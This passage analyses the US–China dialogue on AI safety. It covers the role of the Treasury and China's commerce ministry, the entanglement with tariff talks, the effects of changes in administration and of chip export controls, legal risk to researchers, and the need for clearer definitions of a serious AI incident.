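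The US Treasury and China's commerce ministry are responsible for the US–China dialogue. They meet often and report to their presidents, which diplomats and scientists seldom do. But they also negotiate tariffs, and the Shenzhen talks covered roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions as well as AI, according to BigGo Finance. An American negotiator who suspects that China has hidden an AI incident may hesitate to raise it a week before a tariff deal. Neither department builds or tests models, so they would need help from technical agencies to run an alert system well.

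The change of American administration explains the form cooperation has taken better than it explains the lack of cooperation. Under Trump, the United States voted against the UN panel and dropped out of the *International AI Safety Report*'s panel. But he also met Xi three times in 2026 and agreed to a regular dialogue, which Biden's government had not secured after Geneva. His government prefers dealing with Beijing directly to joining large groups. Another political change could still upset the arrangement. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named shifting politics in Washington, an unfinished tariff deal and new chip restrictions as tests of the improved relationship.

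American chip restrictions have damaged the talks with China less than many people expected. Chinese officials raised them in Geneva, and nothing followed. In September 2026 the negotiators set the subject aside and agreed on a channel within a week, and in November the presidents met even though Washington had tightened the controls days earlier. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved. These disputes are more likely to obstruct work on hardware, since Chinese engineers have little reason to help design a monitoring device for chips that their companies may not buy.

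Legal risk affects individual scientists more than governments. American export rules mostly exempt research that scientists intend to publish, so the risk is greatest for unpublished work, such as a new elicitation technique or the design of a security device. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted several academics over their links to China, and some of the cases collapsed. Researchers who remember those cases may avoid even lawful projects. China's draft export controls could now worry Chinese scientists in a similar way. The available counts of joint AI safety papers leave out 2023 onwards, so they don't measure how much any of these rules has discouraged researchers since then.

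Vague terms such as "serious incident" and "where appropriate" let each signatory interpret the promise as it liked, which is probably why the texts appeared so quickly. They also make the promise harder to act on, because an official on duty at night needs to know whether a particular failure requires a telephone call. The American and Chinese governments could fix this more easily than any of the other problems by publishing a definition with a few examples and then practising on an invented incident.
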